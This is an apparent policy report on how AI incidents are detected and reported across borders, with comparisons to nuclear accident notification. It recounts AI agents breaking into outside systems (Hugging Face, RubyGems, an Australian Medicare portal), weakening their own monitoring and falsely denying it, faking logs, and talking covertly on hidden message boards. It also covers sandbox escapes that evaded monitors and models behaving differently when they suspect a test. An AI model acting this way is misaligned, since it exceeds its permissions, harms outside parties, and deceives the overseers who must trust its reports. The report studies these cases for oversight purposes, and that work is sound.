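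Inside a company, an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks on its own) may have similar access to an employee's. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If an agent succeeded, the evidence would not last as long. Logs expire even if nothing tampers with them. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, and a 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep most of their logs for two and a half years. American AI companies seem mostly to set their own retention periods.

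When an AI agent reaches other people's computers, the victims have their own records, but they will probably suspect a person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Someone used much the same method in an attack on the compression tool XZ Utils that came to light in 2024. Most people assume that humans were responsible, but nobody has publicly identified them.

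Theft of a model's weights can be very hard to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing stops working. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second. The developer and its network operator might both have a record of the transfer, but in a data centre that moves such volumes all day, it would look like a backup.

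Outsiders may learn that a model was stolen only when someone publishes or uses the copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an early version. If the leaker had kept the copy on private machines, outsiders would have had no answers to compare.

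Physical and economic damage is the easiest to notice, but its cause can take a long time to establish. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index briefly fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Although US regulators could demand the trading records, they took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one firm's automated sell order. Economists have since disputed that explanation. A foreign government would have had little evidence beyond the prices and newspaper reports.

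### Four steps to detection

For another country to learn of a failure from its traces, four things have to happen in turn. The effect has to leave the developer's systems. Someone has to log it. Someone then has to recognise it as the work of an AI system, and finally someone has to tie it to the country where it arose. The detection probability is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

where each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones have.

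The figures in this example are invented. Suppose half of all serious failures leave the developer's systems, and someone logs 60 per cent of those. Suppose also that someone recognises an AI system's work in 30 per cent of the logged cases and attributes half of the recognised cases to the right country. Out of 1,000 serious failures, 500 leave the developer's systems, 300 are logged, 90 are recognised as the work of AI, and the other country learns of 45, or 4.5 per cent.

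With these figures, perfect logging would raise the result only from 4.5 to 7.5 per cent, while perfect recognition would raise it to 15 per cent. So a government that wanted to detect more failures would gain most by getting better at telling an AI agent from a human hacker. Monitors of nuclear explosions in the air can use the double flash to recognise them.

A low chance of detection per incident adds up over many incidents. With 20 independent failures, each with a 4.5 per cent chance of detection, the other country would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting at least one. In practice the failures would not be independent, because people who have learned to recognise one agent's work can search old records for more of it.

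*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traces how AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026 to RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share Ruby code. The registry noticed at once and closed new registrations for four days, and a member of its security team called it a "major malicious attack". Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but were puzzled by its purpose, because the packages were fetching publicly available documents from British local government websites.

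Within days, the effect had spread outside the developer and the registry had logged it, but recognising it took four months. On 11 September, Kitts and colleagues publicly attributed the packages to internal OpenAI agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection program classified the samples they tested as entirely AI-written. OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026).

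The letters "oai" are weak evidence on their own, because anyone could have typed them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more persuaded by the resemblance to agents that had attacked disused wikis, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. So even this outside investigation relied partly on a self-report about a different incident.

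Identifying OpenAI's internal agents was enough to tie the attack to the United States. Linking an attack to a country would be much harder if the model's weights were public, because someone in a third country can download a Chinese or American model and run it, and the model's style of working would not show who was operating it. Two governments could agree that an AI system had attacked a hospital and still disagree about which of them, if either, should have sent a notice.

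### What developers know about their own models

A notification duty works only if the developer knows of the incident, and it may not. Kitts and colleagues reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible for the attack. According to Willison, either OpenAI had still not found the attack in its own logs, although two other incidents had given it cause to look, or it had found the attack and stayed silent. If a notification duty had covered the attack, only the second would have been concealment, but RubyGems would have heard nothing in either case.

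Searching thoroughly for incidents is a large job. Anthropic knew of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. To check for other cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about models reaching the internet, but the first scan would have missed a failure that stayed within the company's network.

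Developers would rather catch a failure as it happens, so they often have a second AI model watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and stop it before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. In May, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, had already warned that oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties relevant to monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

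One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Among the models AISI had tested before, the best could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. As 凤凰网 also reports, recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

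AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

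The models were following the testers' instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to escape, not their inclination to do so. Still, a developer that relied on such a monitor might have no reason to check its logs, even if they contained evidence of a real escape.

Models also increasingly take into account that they may be being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

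The 96 per cent figure covers cases in which a model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it acted on that thought. Anthropic has a stricter measure, based on tools that examine a model's internal states, which counts the cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic found this in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent in three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic has said little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

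In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating, and it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

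AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have acknowledged that their latest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. A developer could therefore miss incidents and honestly tell its government that it had nothing to report. A duty to report only known incidents might also give it a reason to search less thoroughly for others.

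### The outages of 11–17 November 2026

Many people suspected AI after a series of technology failures in the United States in November 2026. The table lists the main failures and the causes reported at the time, mostly from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 email and office services worldwide | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer |
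| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which halted flights nationwide for more than four hours | Instability in old equipment |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A system outage, not explained further |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the Marriott hotel chain | A technical issue |
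| 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which an official later linked to security patches |

These effects were highly visible. Some 12,000 flights were cancelled on 13 November alone, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards), and customers of several other large banks reported trouble three days later. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) noted that AI was the chief suspect, but cited one commentator who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

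Even the government gave more than one account of the outages. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning super intelligence. Mullin described a program that writes code and fixes itself, so that one change sets off others. He was also "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack. But the administration said there was no indication that the latest outages were linked, and Microsoft said its own failure did not stem from AI or agents.

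AI does seem to be indirectly connected to the outages. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had caused the NSA's outage. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relayed a report that Wall Street and NSA sources had given Congress a similar explanation for the outages in general. The headline goes further than the evidence. If AI found the flaws correctly and people then installed the fixes too hastily, no AI system malfunctioned, and the outages were not AI incidents as this report uses the term. A program that rewrote its own code and brought down a bank, as in Mullin's description, would be an AI incident.

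The two versions would have looked much the same from Beijing. China could watch the flights stop and read that the banks were in difficulty, so the effects were public and recorded. Detection would have failed at recognition, because the evidence of each failure's cause was in the operators' own logs. China could have asked Washington for an explanation, but the answer would have come from the same companies and agencies that had already explained the failures publicly.

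Outages are also common, so a monitor that treated each one as a possible AI incident would raise far more false alarms than true ones. A real cyberattack reported that month had no effect that ordinary people noticed. Someone had breached an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency, and the public learned of it from press reports citing an anonymous source.

### The view that serious failures seldom stay internal

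A sceptic could reply that the most worrying failures will rarely stay hidden, because a model can't seize large amounts of computing power, steal money or damage a power grid without touching systems that belong to someone else. On this view, an escape that ends inside the company has done limited harm almost by definition. Incidents in 2026 give this view some support. Besides the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies. The agents could also be careless, and one of those on RubyGems left a comment in its code describing it as a "malicious crawler".

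This is a good argument about clumsy agents, but a list of known incidents will consist mostly of those that reached outsiders or that a developer chose to disclose, so it can't show how many others stayed internal. Future agents may also be less careless. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do, and AISI's sandbox results suggest the same.

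The argument is weaker for stolen weights. The theft is serious as soon as the copy is complete, because the thief can then remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. The developer could know about the theft for months before anyone else saw a sign of it.

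## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the victim noticed the break-in before the developer did. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within about two days but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May but did not connect their agents with the break-in until 20 July.

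### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's systems constantly produce security alerts, most of them harmless, and the company uses a language model to sort them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the break-in came to light when this system linked several signals. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and the agents lost their access on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

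The company had logged more than 17,000 events in the attack. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. The company says this work would usually take days. A government that relied on another country's commercial models to investigate an attack could have its requests blocked in the same way.

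Within days, Hugging Face concluded that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, which had carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. In the RubyGems case, the same recognition took four months. But Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used or who was running it, and it reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

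### The warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment with some of the models' safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said that from May onwards, agents in various training runs and tests had used this service to leave one another messages, and that some had found ways through it to the internet.

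OpenAI's staff saw signs of this at least three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

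These repairs suggest that OpenAI treated the trouble in early July mainly as a software fault. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. It is hard to call this concealment, because various people had seen pieces of the problem but apparently nobody in a position to report it had put them together.

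An alert about a different attack finally led to the discovery. On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and concluded within a day that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

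Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack from the server name, so OpenAI's self-report may mainly have saved time. But the two companies already did business with each other. An American company and a Chinese ministry would probably be much less willing to compare server logs.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model. A notification duty between states would have a similar gap if negotiators limited it to models on the market.

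### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, published an outside report on the same day as OpenAI's. It had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

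The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower dates of 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts come from that week. The scope excluded the agents' misbehaviour in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident. The public therefore has little information about the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on beyond the company's self-report.

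There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR caught the agents making several errors and could not rule out that they had sometimes misled it.

Accounts of the incident give different numbers of agents, mostly because they count different things. One figure in the table comes from *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the attack to general readers, and the others come from METR.

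| Number of agents | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym in early July |
| 1,196 | Agents whose transcripts from 7–13 July turned up in a search for the main message board: 1,074 running on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part on the message board, in METR's rounded figure |
| 1,206 | Agents on which the website has data and which were involved "somehow" |
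| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, of which more than 90 per cent joined it |

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives 533 as the number of attackers, but METR uses that figure for the agents already on the board. At least 480 of those agents joined the attack, and the other 200 or so attackers presumably arrived later.

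None of the agents is known to have alerted a human. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that only a handful considered it. However, the agents' written reasoning often made their intentions plain. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check such reasoning far more widely, and says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

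The two reports disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation seems more convincing, because an agent that is confident its task has no solution has little reason to search for one. Leech and Fraser also agree with METR.

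The reports also give different figures for the impossible tasks, which seem to have prompted much of the cheating. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both figures could be right if models had solved some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways.

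A more serious discrepancy is over whether agents altered their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its collection, in which agents had faked the results of some commands. METR considers these small and obvious tests, and both reports find that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant a different set of logs. Even if a company was completely honest, anyone checking its report against its transcripts would have to consider whether an agent had altered the transcripts.

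### Traces on public websites

Some of the evidence had been on public websites all along. In August, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* described a public repository that had automatically captured some of the agents' malicious code. The researchers also came across exposed keys and worked with Hugging Face to get them removed.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported a much larger find on 25 September. Two weeks earlier, three people at a start-up called Parse had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They searched public services that scan web links and found a chain of shortened links. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The fragments formed a program for exploring Hugging Face's internal network, and a second chain referred to OpenAI's internal package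 service. The team then scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads, the pieces of code that the agents had tried to run.

The public learned from these payloads that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, ignored a warning that the data they were taking was sensitive, and tried to delete evidence of what they had done. The investigators published the payloads after removing credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems.

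Much less of this was new to Hugging Face. When the investigators contacted it on 21 September, the company confirmed that the payloads matched ones it already had and that it had revoked the stolen credentials. It also knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. The investigators told OpenAI on 24 September, the day before they published.

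A foreign intelligence service that knew where to look could therefore have read much of the attack code without help from either company. But the investigators could interpret what they found because OpenAI had already admitted its role and described the package service. Without that self-report, the links might have been as puzzling as the RubyGems packages were in May. Similarly, analysts found the submarine K-129 in their recordings only once they had a reason to look.

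*The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report that six sets of independent investigators had identified more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. One of the investigators, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, counted 18.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face breach also led OpenAI to review its older records, and in mid-August it found an incident that the victim had missed. On 18 June, one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, says the agent reached four government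 systems.

The Australian authorities do not appear to have noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. Five weeks after the break-in, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice on the risks of AI agents that discussed the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read the email the next day. The agency informed the Signals Directorate on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The government told the public on 24 September. Earlier that month, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Emails and texts from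 this period, which the government later released, show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The public waited 98 days to learn of the breach. If OpenAI found it on 15 August, the company was unaware of it for the first 58 days, then knew for 26 days before telling Australia. OpenAI waited because it wanted to complete its investigation and send a detailed account, and has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Another 14 days passed between OpenAI telling the Australian government and the public finding out. A duty to report at once could have saved most of the 26 days, but none of the first 58. A shared template and a staffed contact point, like those that Karson and Koh propose for the US–China channel, might have saved some of the last 14.

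Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). With such minor effects, the breach would probably fall below the threshold that Karson and Koh suggest, even though it involved a foreign company's agent inside government systems.

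### OpenAI's disclosures in the autumn

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so anyone who relied on the October list learned of them four or five months late. OpenAI itself decided what counted as a case. Outsiders had exposed the RubyGems attack before the October list came out, and it is hard to say how many of the 19 cases would have become public without such outside pressure.

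Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases that outsiders would probably not have found. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Weaker monitoring would have made it harder for OpenAI to notice the next incident.

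OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. By coincidence, the pause began on the day Bessent told reporters about his proposed notification mechanism, and it was still in force during Xi's visit to the United States.

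There is no public sign that the American government raised the incident with its Chinese guests, and it had no obligation to. The incident may have been too small to matter to the Chinese side. But a Chinese official who learned that a leading American laboratory had halted work on its strongest models might well have wanted to know why, and could have imagined something worse than what had happened.

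### The ROME agent

Public accounts of AI incidents inside Chinese laboratories are scarce. The clearest is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by research teams linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba about building an AI agent called ROME. The teams report that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining.

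The researchers at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions, which nobody had instructed it to take. As at OpenAI, staff first mistook an AI system's behaviour for an ordinary security problem, and only the developer had the records that could show otherwise.

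The firewall belonged to the same corporate group as the agent, so a foreign government would have had no access to the alerts. The researchers described the episode in a short passage of a long paper posted at the end of December 2025. The press seems to have picked it up only in March 2026. No outsider appears to have confirmed the account, although the researchers had little obvious reason to invent it.

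There is one well-known Chinese case and a long list of American ones, but we can infer very little from this about which country has more incidents. Many of the American cases became public because independent researchers, journalists and affected companies published what they found, and Chinese developers probably face less scrutiny of that kind. The public record of nuclear weapons accidents is lopsided in a similar way.

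### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases by who noticed first and how long others waited. It includes the RubyGems attack from May.

| Case | Who noticed first, and how | How long the affected party waited | How long the public waited | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | The registry, from a flood of packages | Noticed at once, but waited four months to learn who was responsible | Days for the attack, four months for OpenAI's role | The link to OpenAI |
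| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, from a review of old records in mid-August | 84 days | 98 days | Press reports on how the notice reached the government |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, from a combination of security alerts | About two days to detect the attack, then a week to learn who was responsible | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | The agents' reasoning, a different account of their motive, and more than 80,000 payloads |
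| Weakened monitoring, autumn | OpenAI, internally | No outside party known | Until 20 October | Nothing so far |
| ROME, 2025 | Alibaba Cloud, from firewall alerts | Alibaba was itself the affected party | Until the paper of December 2025 | Publicity in March 2026 |

Several of these discoveries depended on one another. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion that weekend, the list of known incidents might be much shorter, although just as many would have happened.

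This is one reason why the known cases can't show how many stay hidden. The number of known incidents is

*K* = *N* × *p*

where *N* is the number that happened and *p* is the share that came to light. Outsiders know only *K*. OpenAI's 19 cases would be consistent with 20 incidents of which 95 per cent came to light, or with 1,900 of which 1 per cent did.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to incidents, the method compares two separate searches:

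*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each search found and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's search found 19 incidents, outsiders found 12, and 6 were on both lists. The estimate would be 19 × 12 / 6, or 38 incidents. The two searches together would have found 25 of them, leaving 13 hidden.

With real AI incidents, the result would probably be too low. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but outsiders have used OpenAI's disclosures to decide where to look, which makes the two lists overlap more than they otherwise would. It also assumes that both searches could have found every incident. Outsiders searching the internet would probably not have found the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because as far as anyone knows they left no trace outside the company.

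## How states have reported accidents when others could and could not detect them

Shortly before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April 1986, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden. About 12 hours later, and almost three days after the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet government admitted that there had been an accident. Nobody can know what it would have said that week if the wind had not carried fallout to Sweden. But we can roughly compare what governments have reported about other accidents that outsiders could detect with what they have reported about those that outsiders could not.

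### Chernobyl and the Swedish air filters

Staff at Forsmark first suspected their own plant. Monitors at the gate had detected contamination on employees who had walked across open ground, although radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal. The first alarm sounded just before 7 a.m. according to a Swedish meteorologist's account in the Kyiv Post, or at 9 a.m. according to Time magazine.

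According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers built to check compliance with nuclear test bans, heard about Forsmark at 12.15 p.m. and analysed the latest filter from its Stockholm station. The proportions of the isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. Each morning the weather service also calculated for the defence institute where the air over its stations had come from, and that day it had come from the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the defence institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

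The analysis took about 45 minutes and used equipment that Sweden had built for another purpose. But radiation had begun to rise at some of the country's fixed measuring stations on the Sunday, and apparently nobody noticed until the alarm at Forsmark.

Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and for six hours Soviet officials denied that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that admitted an accident and a damaged reactor but gave no date or radiation warning. The timing suggests that the Swedish measurements forced the announcement, though the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had discussed the accident that day and may have been close to making a statement anyway.

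Some of the delay was due to ignorance. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that the first official report to the Politburo was badly wrong. It said the fire was out and the reactor core was being cooled, and it advised against evacuating the nearby city. Soviet leaders soon learned that the accident was much worse and decided to evacuate the city, so by Monday they were withholding what they knew.

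Foreign governments could now be sure that the accident had happened, but not of its details. A government that has spent hours denying an accident will struggle to get even its true statements believed. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet figure of two dead was "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

Detection abroad also helped only if the detecting government was willing to disclose what it found. A Polish station at Mikołajki detected the cloud on the same Monday, but Poland's communist authorities at first concealed the news, according to Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026).

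### The 1986 Early Notification Convention

No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. Five months after the accident, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It requires a state to give notice of an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

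The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply the details it has, including the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps. It must also send updates, answer affected states' questions as far as reasonably practicable, and keep a contact point available at all hours. The 1971 accidents agreement contained almost none of these requirements.

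Like the 1971 agreement, though, the convention has no verification system, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it is significant for other states. Article 8 comes closest to supporting independent detection. It lets a state without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible, if that state borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

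The duty therefore covers roughly those accidents that a neighbour's instruments would detect anyway. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, said they would report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent attacking foreign hospitals, but probably not the theft of a model's weights if it had not yet harmed anyone abroad.

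### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues gathered some 1,300 measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). The measurements came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Masson and colleagues concluded that a large, undeclared accident had occurred at a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent reactor fuel, possibly the Russian complex at Mayak.

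Later work strengthened the case. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined an air filter that had been running in Vienna when the cloud passed. Its mix of stable ruthenium isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor and did not fit the production of weapons plutonium. Mayak is one of very few plants that reprocess such fuel. The fuel also seems to have left its reactor no more than about two years earlier, which is unusually recent. At the time, Mayak had an order for a compact radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have required spent fuel this recent.

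Another proposed explanation was that a satellite with a nuclear battery had burned up in the atmosphere. That would have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground, but measurements showed more near the ground, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*.

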